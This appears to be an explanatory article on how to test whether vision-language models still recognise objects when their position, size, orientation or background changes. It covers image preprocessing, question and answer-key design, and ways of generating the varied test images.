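# Testing whether large vision-language models recognise objects when position, scale, orientation and context change

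## What is varied, and how a vision-language model sees an image

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use LVLMs to caption photographs, read charts and screenshots, and answer questions such as "What animal is this?" A model that correctly identifies a cat in one photograph may misidentify it when the same cat is in a corner of the frame, appears smaller, lies on its back or is in a bathtub. Researchers test for this weakness by changing the object's position, scale, orientation or context, one at a time, then repeating the question and checking whether the answer changes.

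### Four ways to change a picture of a cat

Suppose the base image, the picture before anyone alters it, is a photograph of a cat in the middle of a living-room rug. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark V²R-Bench, sorts the possible changes into four variations. In a position variation, the cat moves to another part of the frame and stays the same size. In a scale variation, it shrinks, say from half the image's width to a tenth. In an orientation variation, it turns. In a context variation, the same cat appears somewhere else, such as on a kitchen counter or in the snow.

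Orientation can change in two ways. Rotating the cat in the plane of the image, like the hand of a clock, shows the same side at another angle, while rotating it out of the plane shows another side and may hide its face. A real cat can also curl up, which changes its shape as well as its orientation, so a strict test needs a cutout or a rigid 3D model. A photographer who takes one step to the left changes the cat's position, its visible side and the background at once, so ordinary photographs are poorly suited to separating the effects of position, scale, orientation and context.

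None of the four variations changes the right answer to "What animal is this?", so they are label-preserving for that question. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) describe this statistically. The distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes between training and testing, while the rule connecting an image $X$ to its label $Y$, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same.

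Noise and blur also preserve the label, up to a point, but they affect the whole image. They are usually tested with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths to pictures from ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most image classifiers train. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these corruptions with changes to the object alone. Blur destroys detail, but moving a cat to the corner of the image does not, as long as the cat stays inside the frame. Scale is an exception among the object changes, because a cat that shrinks far enough loses detail much as it would if blurred.

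Adversarial images differ from naturally varied ones in how they are made. In the standard attack, the attacker computes a change to the pixels that makes a particular model fail. Djolonga and colleagues therefore separate worst-case performance under attack from average performance under natural changes. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used optimisation to search for poses of 3D objects that fool a classifier, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places that work on the boundary between the two fields. A fire truck on its side is a natural sight even if an algorithm picked the angle. But a search for failures shows only that they exist. To learn how common they are, a tester has to sample angles without regard to the model's answers.

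### Invariance and equivariance

Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer to a question about image $x$, and let $T$ be a variation of the image. The answer is invariant under $T$ if $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. For example, a cat is still a cat when the image is upside down. The answer is equivariant if it changes in a known way, $f(T(x)) = \rho_T(f(x))$, where $\rho_T$ is the corresponding change in the answer. For example, rotating an upward arrow 90 degrees clockwise changes the correct answer to "Which way does the arrow point?" from "up" to "right".

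Fan and colleagues use both kinds of question. One task asks the model to name an object from 90 classes, and the other asks which of eight directions an arrow points. Invariance is a property of a question paired with a variation, not of the object. An arrow's direction is invariant when the arrow moves across the page without turning, but if the question is where a cat is in the picture, the answer has to change when the cat moves. A model that discarded all information about orientation would do very well at naming rotated cats and very badly at reading arrows, which is a good reason to test both.

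### From pixels to an answer

Most LVLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, in that order. In the notation of Fan and colleagues, the encoder turns the image $I$ into feature vectors $v = E_v(I)$, and the projector maps these into the language model's input space as $h = P(v)$. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece from $h$, the question and what it has written so far.

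Before a vision-language model processes an image, software resizes it. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a simple example. Its software pads the image to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). A photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high therefore shrinks to 336 by 252, with padding filling the rest of the square, and a cat 400 pixels wide in the original ends up about 34 pixels wide.

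The encoder then cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 patches along each side and 576 in all. A cat one tenth as wide as the image spans 33.6 pixels, or 2.4 patches. Depending on its position, it touches three or four patches across its width but fills only one or two of them completely. If the cat were square, it would fill between one and four whole patches, and the other patches it touches would also contain part of the rug. A shift of a few pixels can change these counts.

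The encoder, a neural network in which every patch exchanges information with every other, turns the patches into feature vectors. A projector then converts these into visual tokens, vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words and pieces of words. The original LLaVA multiplied the feature vectors $Z_v$ by a single matrix $W$ to get the visual tokens, $H_v = W Z_v$ (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The visual tokens enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it for a later model, Qwen2.5-VL.

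Newer models take in more pixels but often merge patches before the language model receives them. Gemma 3 averages a 64 by 64 grid of patches down to 16 by 16 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In the Qwen models, each visual token represents a two-by-two block of patches, and *VTCBench* (2025) gives the resulting token counts. The arithmetic for the cat at a tenth of the image's width is as follows.

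| Model and input size | Patches | Visual tokens | Cat's width in patches | Cat's width in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023), 336 px | 24 × 24 | 24 × 24 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| InternVL3.5 (2025), one 448 px view | 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 (2025), 896 px | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025), 896 px | 64 × 64 | 32 × 32 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL (2025), 896 px | 56 × 56 | 28 × 28 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

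Gemma 3 processes seven times as many pixels as LLaVA-1.5 but represents the cat with fewer tokens. Each Gemma 3 token summarises 16 patches, so it is more likely to mix information about the cat and the rug, though having fewer tokens does not necessarily mean that less information gets through.

### Where position, size and rotation could matter

Resizing mainly affects tests of object size, because the detail it removes never reaches the encoder. The amount lost can vary even for the same file and model, depending on a single parameter in the request. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives an example for GPT-5.6, where a 6,000 by 6,000 image becomes 35,344 patches at one detail setting and 2,500 at another. These are grids of 188 and 50 patches a side, so a cat a tenth as wide as the image spans about 19 patches or five. Anthropic documents a similar step for Claude, in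 which the software shrinks an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels to 924 by 1,307, then pads the bottom and right edges until the sides are multiples of 28.

Some models cut a large image into tiles instead, and position matters there as well. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) describes how InternVL3 does this. The software chooses the grid of at most 12 tiles whose aspect ratio is closest to the image's, stretches the image to fit, cuts it into squares of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. A cat lying across a tile boundary reaches the encoder in two pieces, and only the thumbnail shows it whole. Rotation can matter too, because the software may choose a different grid when a landscape image is turned on its side.

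Enlarging an image does not always give a model more visual tokens for the objects in it. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) raised the input from 224 to 2,048 pixels and found that InternVL models used the same number of tiles for 70.2% of questions. In the QwenVL models, which resize continuously, the number of visual tokens grew at least 34-fold over the same range. For both families, enlarging the whole image is different from enlarging an object within it.

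A small shift redistributes the cat among the patches, and a rotation changes both what each patch contains and how the patches showing the cat are arranged. Yung and colleagues looked for effects of this grid in vision transformers, the patch-based networks that most LVLMs use as encoders. They placed objects at 56 by 56 positions, with several positions per patch, and found no grid-like pattern in accuracy. This is reassuring for large objects. The object in their standard location images fills 20% of the area, so a square object would be about six of their finer patches wide. A cat only 2.4 patches wide could be more sensitive to where it falls on the grid.

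Position and orientation effects in the encoder depend mostly on its training pictures. Photographers usually centre their subject and keep it upright, so the encoder has trained on fewer off-centre or rotated objects. The projector is a less likely source of a pure position effect, at least in LLaVA, because it applies the same weights to every patch vector regardless of the patch's position (though the vector itself may still carry traces of position). The language model then receives a flat sequence. In LLaVA-1.5's grid, two vertically adjacent patches end up 24 places apart, and the model has to infer that they are neighbours. To address this, Qwen3.5 encodes the two-dimensional coordinates of each visual token, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Context can affect recognition in the encoder, where information from cat patches and rug patches mixes, and again in the language model,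 which has learned from text what living rooms usually contain. The arithmetic shows only where something could go wrong, and separate experiments are needed to find which component fails.

### Tests before LVLMs

Researchers had been testing image classifiers on turned and moved objects for years. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, usually ImageNet's 1,000. An early study, *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015), photographed objects on a turntable with 11 cameras, producing 1,320 pictures of each object per background.

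Alcorn and colleagues rendered 30 objects, mostly vehicles, on a plain background and showed them to Inception-v3, a strong classifier of its day. It was right 83% of the time on views typical of ImageNet, but its median accuracy across objects was 3.09% on random poses. Rotation alone does not explain the 3.09%, because the poses also varied in distance from the camera. The correct answers came heavily from objects close up, so many of the failures must have involved objects that were small as well as turned. There was also separate evidence of sensitivity to rotation, since changes of about ten degrees or less could be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

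*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on real photographs. Crowd workers posed household objects at home in one of 50 rotations, from one of three viewpoints and in one of four kinds of room, and the researchers kept 50,000 images of 313 classes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45% worse on the classes the two collections share. Between the best and worst settings, accuracy differed by 20% for rotation and by 15% each for viewpoint and background. Position was almost untested because the objects were largely centred, and the researchers left out living things that workers could not safely pose, such as cats. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the classifiers were given whole cluttered scenes rather than only the area inside the object's bounding box. If the expected label is "teapot" but the scene also contains a chair, "chair" may be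 a fair answer that counts as an error, so clutter probably explains some of the drop.

SI-Score, which Djolonga and colleagues released and Yung and colleagues later used to compare types of network, sacrifices realism for control. It consists of 614 cut-out objects pasted onto 867 nature backgrounds, with one property varied per set: size from 1% to 100% of the image's area, location over 441 points, or rotation in steps of 20 degrees. (At 1% of the area, a square object is a tenth as wide as a square image, which is the 2.4-patch case again.) Larger networks with more training data were less affected by changes in all three properties, but larger-scale training did not solve every problem. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on rendered objects and found that accuracy dropped by 14.5 to 45.5% when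 the objects were not upright. Most networks did slightly worse when objects were rotated out of the image plane than within it. When they combined rotation about three axes with changes of size, accuracy dropped by 24.5 to 78.2%, roughly what one gets by multiplying the probabilities that a network still recognises the object after each change alone.

LVLMs inherit much of this directly. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. Yung and colleagues had already found that CLIP was less sensitive to location than a conventional network, even though that network scored over ten points higher on ImageNet. But an LVLM also does things a classifier cannot, and each complicates the test.

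A vision-language model answers in free text, so the same answer can be worded in different ways. Asked for the colour of a man's yellow shirt, an early version of LLaVA replied with a full sentence. When Liu and colleagues added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", it replied with one word. A tester who compares strings would count these as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. The tester also has to decide whether "kitten" is a correct answer for a cat.

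It also brings a language model's biases, which can produce a plausible answer with little help from the image. Liu and colleagues report that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions. If every test picture contains a cat and the question is "Is there a cat in this picture?", such a model can answer correctly across all positions, scales, orientations and contexts, whether or not it has found the cat.

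A vision-language model also accepts questions about relations between objects, and the correct answers to these can change when an object moves. The answer to "What animal is this?" is the same wherever the cat is in the frame, but the answer to "Is the cat to the left of the sofa?" changes if the tester moves the cat to the other side. If the tester doesn't update the answer key, the model's correct answer will be marked wrong.

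## Choosing questions whose answers survive the change

Before making any varied images, a tester has to work out how each variation affects the right answer. Answers are usable if they stay the same (invariant) or change predictably with the image (equivariant). Some variations leave the answer undefined, because a careful person looking at the new image could no longer determine it, and the tester has to remove those items.

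The table shows whether the answers to four questions survive each change. Each base image clearly shows the dog, ball, sign or arrow. The shift changes only that object's position, the shrinking only its size, and the new background only its surroundings. The clockwise quarter turn and the mirror flip apply to the whole image. "Left" means the left half of the image as displayed.

| Question | Shift | Shrink | Quarter turn | Mirror flip | New background |
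|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Same | Same while a person can make out the dog | Same | Same | Same |
| Is the ball on the left? | Changes if the ball crosses the middle | Same | "Yes" if the ball was in the lower half | Reversed | Same |
| What does the sign say? | Same | Same until the letters blur, then undefined | Usually the same | Usually undefined | Same |
| Which way does the arrow point? | Same | Same while a person can make out the arrowhead | Turns with the image: up becomes right | Left and right swap, up and down stay | Same |

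Most of the "same" entries depend on the object staying visible, but preprocessing can crop it out without the tester noticing. The standard preprocessing for CLIP-type models crops an image to its central square, so a dog at the far end of a wide picture may never reach the encoder. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) avoids this problem by making every synthetic test image a 224-pixel square. If a new background already contains a dog, "yes" remains correct, but the model can give that answer without recognising the dog that the tester pasted in.

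For the ball question, we measure position from the centre of the image, with $x$ increasing to the right and $y$ increasing upwards. A clockwise quarter turn moves a ball at $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$, so it lands on the left exactly when it started in the lower half ($y < 0$). A ball that started halfway up lands on the vertical midline, where the question has no clear answer. A mirror flip moves a ball at $(x, y)$ to $(-x, y)$, which reverses the answer for any ball off the vertical midline.

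Questions about signs are awkward because turning a sign can change what it appears to say. People can read most signs sideways, but an N on its side looks like a Z, and a house number 66 becomes 99 upside down. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested text and pictures turned by 180 degrees and found that many models could read both the upright and the upside-down version, so it is reasonable to expect a model to read a turned sign. Mirrored text is a bigger problem because, although some people can decode it, a "b" has become a "d" and there is no convention for what the sign now says. The safest course is to drop mirrored text unless it looks the same both ways, as "MOM" does.

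The same reasoning applies to other questions and changes. *Self-Aug* (2025) uses it in reverse by prompting a model to pick the change that would spoil a given question. Its examples pair "Is the mirror above the TV?" with a vertical flip, and "Is this photo taken indoors?" with a random crop, which may remove the background needed to answer. *SVQA-R1* (2025), a training method that uses flipped images, lists object attributes, counts and the overall scene among the things a horizontal flip does not change.

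The word "left" becomes ambiguous when a whole image is rotated, because it could refer to the picture or to the original scene. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) rotated images by 180 degrees and told the models to answer "in terms of the image exactly as it is displayed". This instruction is sensible, but they omitted it from the prompt for the unrotated images, so the prompt and the image changed together. Using it in every condition would have made the comparison cleaner.

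Equivariant questions can reveal that a model is ignoring the image. Cui and colleagues mirrored the images behind 383 left-right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark. Mirroring always swaps the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer to both images must be wrong about one of them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did this on 46.0% of the questions, InternVL3-2B on 19.8%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8.6% and Qwen3-VL-4B on 6.3% (all four models date from 2025). A tester who wrongly assumed that mirroring left the answers unchanged would have counted every repeated answer as robustness.

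### Where the items come from

The tester can build items from scratch, with one known object in a known place. *CIVET* (2025) puts a single object in one grid cell after another and asks about its shape, sheen and position. Moving the object changes its position but not its shape or sheen, so the same images test both invariance and equivariance. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* places an object one, three or five patches wide in the central cell or the outer ring, which separates the effects of position and size.

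Purpose-built items make the answer key easy to write, but they tend to lack variety. Fan and colleagues describe their object task as having 90 classes, yet their appendix lists only ten objects: eight animals, a car and a plane. With ten objects, a model that struggles only with the particular turtle used could lose a tenth of the score.

Existing benchmarks offer far more variety, but their questions were not written with moved or turned objects in mind. Fan and colleagues say they use such benchmarks only where the variations preserve the right answer, but they don't describe how they found those cases. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) shifted, cropped and rotated benchmark images by up to 30 degrees and treated all these changes as preserving the content. It calls questions about spatial relations "a partial exception" and leaves separate figures for them to future work,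 so its answer-change rates include answers that should have changed as well as model errors. It also found similar rates for changes to pixel values, which cannot move anything, so answers that should have changed probably don't explain the whole effect.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, did sort their questions. They took them from *NaturalBench* (2024), a benchmark of 7,600 English question-and-image samples based on ordinary photographs, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out those whose answers would change if the image turned. The prompt named three kinds:

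- positions relative to the frame, such as a corner or the centre;
- directions in which something faces, moves or points;
- orderings along an axis, such as "third from the right".

The prompt excluded intrinsic attributes, such as a car's colour, and relations within the scene, such as whether a cup is on a table.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees and compared how often answers changed in the two groups of questions. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed markedly more often, as they should. But a considerable number of answers to the other questions also changed, even though rotating an image does not change the correct answers to those questions.

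The sorting has weaknesses. Claude judged the questions from their text alone, and Rosenfeld and colleagues report no human check. One of their examples of an orientation-dependent question asks whether a mural shows a woman sitting with "her right arm outstretched". That looks like a mistake, since rotating the picture doesn't change which arm is her right, though a mirror flip would make it look like her left. A single label per question is also too coarse. The answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" stays the same when the image is tilted by 30 degrees but not by 90, so each label should apply to a question at a specific angle.

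Composite images are a compromise between building test images from scratch and using existing ones. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 captioned photographs from LAION, a large collection of web images. Each photograph was placed in a 3 × 3 grid with eight random distractors and moved through all nine cells, which gave 90,000 test images. The model had to say whether any of the smaller pictures matched the caption. The correct answer stays the same wherever the photograph is placed, and no objects have to be cut out of their backgrounds. Each cell is 280 pixels wide, exactly 20 of Qwen2.5-VL's 14-pixel patches, so for that model moving the photograph between cells doesn't change how it lines up with the patch grid.

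The correct answer is also always "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% in all nine cells. Differences between cells are still informative, because always answering "yes" cannot produce them, but the overall score is weak evidence of recognition. Adding grids in which no picture matches the caption would fix this. Composites also test whether a model can find one picture among nine, which is harder than naming a single object and a slightly different skill.

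### Removing images with no clear answer

Some pictures don't show which way is up. This doesn't matter if the question is "What is this?", because rotating an object doesn't change what it is, but it can make a question about orientation unanswerable. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether an image was upright or had been rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. The answer is obvious for a photograph of someone standing, but a tabletop seen from directly above may look equally natural in all four orientations.

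Niu and colleagues began with 300 internet photographs from an existing dataset, Spatial-MM. They cropped each one to a square, because the shape of the frame could otherwise give the rotation away. They then filtered the images in two stages:

1. One annotator accepted images with obvious cues, discarded those that looked much the same at every angle, and flagged the doubtful ones.
2. Three raters saw each flagged image in all four orientations, shuffled among the others, and chose the rotation from a list. The researchers dropped an image if two or more raters got it wrong.

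The annotator flagged 27 of the first 300 images as doubtful, and the researchers dropped two of those based on the raters' answers. For a human baseline, they combined the remaining 25 with 25 new images that were just as doubtful. The raters' accuracy on these 50 was 0.99 for upright images and for rotations of 90 and 180 degrees, and 0.97 for 270 degrees. None of the models could reliably tell 90 from 270 degrees, and ambiguous images can't explain much of that failure.

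The human baseline is slightly circular, because the raters who set it also decided which images to keep. The effect is small, since accuracy would still be between 0.93 and 0.95 if the two rejected images were put back and all three raters had misjudged them in every orientation. A bigger limitation is that all three raters were computer science students with experience of AI research, and one was an author of the paper. That author was also the only annotator in the first stage, so about 275 of the 300 images in the main set depend on one person's judgement. These should be the easy ones, but nobody measured human accuracy on them.

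### Making sure the item needs the image

A model can look robust without using the image by habitually answering "yes", but also by answering from the text alone, which many questions in existing benchmarks allow. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of each question and measured 66.7% accuracy on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers expert knowledge. It attributes this to wording that gives the answer away and to questions that can be answered from general knowledge. A model can also guess correctly when one answer is much more common than the others. According to *NaturalBench*, the answer to a recurring question in the benchmark MME, "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?", is "yes" 97.5% of the time.

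*NaturalBench* guards against this by pairing every question with two similar photographs that have different answers. The pairs came from photographs whose captions CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, mixed up. ChatGPT then wrote questions meant to have a different answer for each photograph. Two people answered each question, with "Unanswerable" among their choices, and *NaturalBench* includes only samples where both agreed on the right answer.

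*NaturalBench* asks each question about two photographs with different correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer for both gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on single answers but zero if a point requires both. In the published results, LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) got 68.9% of single answers right but both answers right on only 39.6% of pairs, while people scored 97.5% and 94.6%. As a further check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of each benchmark's questions and answers, without images. It scored well above chance on six earlier benchmarks but only at chance on *NaturalBench*.

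A robustness test can easily reuse this design by putting a cat in the same place, at the same size and on the same background as the dog, and asking "Is there a dog?" about both images. If the test also reuses the original photographs, answers may change more often than they would on ordinary ones, because the authors chose pairs that CLIP handles poorly and many LVLMs use CLIP as their encoder.

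The other check is to ask the questions without the image and measure how far accuracy falls, a difference called the visual gain. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40 to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9% without it, so those questions clearly need the image. The case is less clear for *HumanVQA* (2026), where accuracy was 57 to 94% with the image and 49 to 60% without it. The weakest model scored 57% with the image, and no model scored below 49% without it, so the image added at most eight points to that model's accuracy.

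When testing a model without images, it is better to keep the prompt unchanged, as the Polish benchmark *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) does. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored higher when the researchers only left the image out than when they also told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Adding such instructions can therefore make a benchmark seem to depend more on the images than it does. Some models require an image, and *HumanVQA* gave those a plain grey one.

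One run without images is also not enough to justify removing a question. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran 522 tasks without images three times. The model passed 67 of them at least once but only four every time. If it had been guessing at random between two answers, it would have passed about ten of those 67 every time, so most of the passes were luck. *DatBench* (2026) deals with luck by running 27 models without images and removing the questions that too many of them solve. It sets a higher threshold for multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess.

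Removing only part of the image is a weaker test. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) randomly deleted 75% of the visual tokens on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, and accuracy fell by only about 3% for Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt that POPE measures vision, but the remaining quarter may well be enough to recognise the object, because the encoder mixed information between patches before the deletion and a large object covers many patches.

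### The form of the answer

Open questions are closest to how people use these models, and their answers are hard to guess. Fan and colleagues ask an open question about objects, "Identify the object in the image", but their arrow prompt lists eight directions to choose from. Guessing would get about one arrow in eight right and almost no objects, so the two scores are not comparable.

With open naming, an answer key that is too strict can make a model look less robust than it is. One of Fan and colleagues' animals is a shiba dog. "Shiba Inu" is surely right, and "dog" probably should be. If the key accepts only the breed, a model that answers "Shiba Inu" at full size and "dog" at a tenth of the width will appear to have stopped recognising the animal, when its answer has only become less specific. The tester should fix the list of accepted names in advance and use it for every variation.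 Trivial differences are easier to handle. Rosenfeld and colleagues, for example, strip capital letters, final full stops and stray spaces before comparing answers.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the synonym problem, but models are biased towards certain answers. *NaturalBench* found a general bias towards "Yes" and towards option B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0% of Cui and colleagues' questions, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%. In CV-Bench, "left" is always option A, so the bias could be towards either the word or the letter. Cui and colleagues therefore reran their main analyses with the options swapped.

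Niu and colleagues shuffle the options afresh for every prompt, which works well for measuring accuracy but can create false answer changes. If a model picks B whenever it is unsure, and the options move between the base image and the shifted one, its answer changes even though the shift had no effect. It is better to shuffle between items but keep one order across all variations of an item, or to run every order on every image if the budget allows. The options alone can also give away the answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* checks for this by keeping the image and the options but deleting the question.

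Some models decline to answer. Fan and colleagues print a reply in which ChatGPT says it doesn't see the arrow, and one in which InternVL describes a pure white background with no recognisable objects. If people can see the object, these replies are recognition failures and should count as wrong, though it helps to record them separately from wrong names. In another of their examples, Gemini was asked which way an animal was facing and replied that the image showed it only on the water's surface, with no sign of where its head or tail was. If that description is accurate, the refusal is correct and the item should not have been in the test.

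## Generating the varied images

Once the questions are ready, the tester needs images in which one property of the object changes and the rest of the picture stays the same. Software can produce thousands of edited images in an afternoon, but almost every edit also changes something else, and that unintended change may be what affects the model's answer.

### The V²R-Bench pipeline

Fan and colleagues build the basic images of V²R-Bench roughly as follows:

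1. Pick a target, either one of the ten objects or an arrow.
2. Choose its position in the frame.
3. Set its size relative to the background, at 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/10, 1/15 or 1/20.
4. Turn it to one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart.
5. Put it on a solid colour or in a scene, using ordinary image processing and diffusion inpainting, in which an image generator fills a masked area to match its surroundings.

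The sizes appear to be fractions of the frame's width and height, since Fan and colleagues equate a tenth of each side with a hundredth of the area. In LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input, the targets would therefore range from 168 pixels across (12 patches) down to about 17 (just over one patch). The dataset contains 428,000 images, including varied versions of existing benchmarks.

Fan and colleagues write the full set of variants of an image $I$ as

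$$\mathcal{D} = \{T(I, v) \mid v \in P \times S \times R \times C\}$$

Here $v$ combines one position from $P$, one size from $S$, one rotation from $R$ and one background from $C$, and $T(I, v)$ is the resulting image. Each original image therefore gives $|P| \times |S| \times |R| \times |C|$ variants.

Nobody could generate that set as defined, because $P$ contains every pixel position, and $S$ and $R$ are continuous ranges. A 336-pixel square has 112,896 positions, so even six sizes, eight directions and two backgrounds would give about 10.8 million variants of one picture, 25 times the size of the whole benchmark. Fan and colleagues must have used far fewer positions, but their list of settings doesn't include them.

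A 3 × 3 grid of positions keeps the number of images manageable. Each object needs 9 × 6 × 8 × 2 = 864 images, so ten objects need 8,640. If one of the two backgrounds is a scene, using a different scene for each object is worthwhile, because a single kitchen can't represent scenes in general.

### How many combinations to test

A full grid like this one contains every combination of the chosen values. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) generates its grid from a settings file that lists which properties vary and which stay fixed. One example combines one to four objects with five levels of blur and makes five or ten images for each of the 20 combinations.

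A full grid can reveal interactions, where the effect of one variation depends on the level of another. Suppose a model names 95% of large objects in the centre, 93% of large objects in a corner and 85% of small objects in the centre. If the effects of position and size add up, it should name 83% of small objects in a corner. If it names only 50%, position and size interact, and a test without small objects in corners would not reveal this.

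Changing one property at a time takes only 22 images per object: the base image, eight other positions, five other sizes, seven other directions and one other background. The results are easy to interpret, but they can't show interactions between properties, and they depend heavily on the base image. If the base object is large, the test will miss a weakness that affects only small objects in corners.

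Random sampling from the full grid is often the best compromise. With 200 random images for each of ten objects, each of the 54 combinations of position and size gets about 37 images. That is enough to detect a large interaction between position and size, especially if the tester pools the four corners, but too few to detect three-way interactions, since each combination of position, size and direction gets fewer than five images.

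*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples images so that each value of each property appears about equally often. This is sensible, but it doesn't balance the combinations of values. If every distant image were a night scene and every close one a day scene, distance and lighting would each look balanced, but nobody could separate their effects. A table counting the images for each pair of values, drawn up before any model is run, would expose the problem.

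A tester can also relax the limits on where objects are placed in stages. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell where one object lies relative to another, first with both on a shared axis, then in a shared plane and finally anywhere in the 3D scene. Comparing the three stages shows whether a model fails even along a single axis or only when it has to combine several.

### Five ways to make the images

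| Method | What the tester controls | What realism suffers | Typical artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting a cutout | Position, size, in-plane rotation and background, to the pixel | Light, shadows and perspective don't match the scene | Hard edges, halos, floating objects |
| Diffusion inpainting | Which object or background appears, and roughly where | Often little at first glance | Malformed or duplicate objects, altered surroundings |
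| 3D rendering | Nearly everything, including viewpoint and light | Surfaces and scenes look simple | Flat textures, tilted models |
| Composite grid | Which cell a whole photograph occupies | The layout is unlike an ordinary photograph | Visible borders between pictures |
| Purpose-made photographs | What a photographer can physically arrange | Almost none | Small differences in light, focus and framing |

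Pasting a cut-out object onto a background works well for testing position, size and in-plane rotation, because the same cut-out can be moved, resized and rotated. Its unnatural outline may make the object easier to find, but since this happens at every position, it should affect the overall score more than the differences between positions. Changing the background is riskier because contrast changes along with context. A black cat, for example, stands out on snow but almost disappears on a dark sofa.

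Some context tests avoid choosing a new scene. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) removed or blurred the background, or masked the object with a silhouette so that the model had to rely mainly on the surroundings. In a small study, *ORIC* (2025) took 50 yes/no questions from POPE and changed the object in each question, keeping the unedited photograph and the correct answer. The new "yes" questions asked about objects that were present but fitted the scene less well, and the new "no" questions asked about absent objects that fitted it better. This avoids editing artefacts, but two objects in the same photograph usually differ in size and position too, so more than context changes.

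### Inpainting and generative editing

Inpainting can put a new object into a real photograph with plausible light and shadow. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to make 97,722 such images, replacing one object in each with one from a randomly chosen category. The generator handled small objects poorly, so they cropped and enlarged the area around the object, generated the replacement there and shrank the result back into place.

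Yang and colleagues then used an object detector to check for the new object and discarded any image that failed three times. In a comparison with human labels on 1,000 images, people agreed with 93.8% of the detector's positive results, but the detector also rejected about a third of the good images. This filter is worrying for a robustness test because it favours objects that are easy for a recognition system to detect, so it probably removes some of the hard cases that the test needs.

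Newer generators don't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues found that stronger models such as Flux and Qwen Image emphasised visual fidelity but lost some spatial precision and some ability to generate out-of-context objects. A generator that has learned what usually appears in a bathroom is less likely to put a horse there, even when the tester requests one.

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) removed an object from each photograph and generated replacements that fitted the scene to different degrees. As a control, they also generated a new object of the original category, such as a laptop in place of a laptop. Any inpainting test should include this control. Comparing the control image with the untouched photograph mainly shows the effect of inpainting, while comparing it with images of objects that fit the scene less well comes closer to showing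 the effect of context.

Merlo and colleagues found that the models they tested scored slightly higher on the regenerated laptop than on the real one. They suggest that subtle artefacts may make inpainted objects easier to pick out. Without the regenerated laptop as a control, a tester comparing the original photograph with one containing an inpainted, out-of-place object could underestimate the effect of context, because the artefacts would be helping the model.

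Text-guided editors change an existing photograph on request. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, used FLUX.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image to make small edits, such as turning a traffic light from red to green. Their software checks each edit in four steps:

1. Find the target object and draw a slightly enlarged mask around it.
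2. Align the edited image with the original, in case the editor has shifted the whole picture.
3. Measure the share of changed pixels inside and outside the mask.
4. Accept the edit if the share is above 10% inside and below 30% outside.

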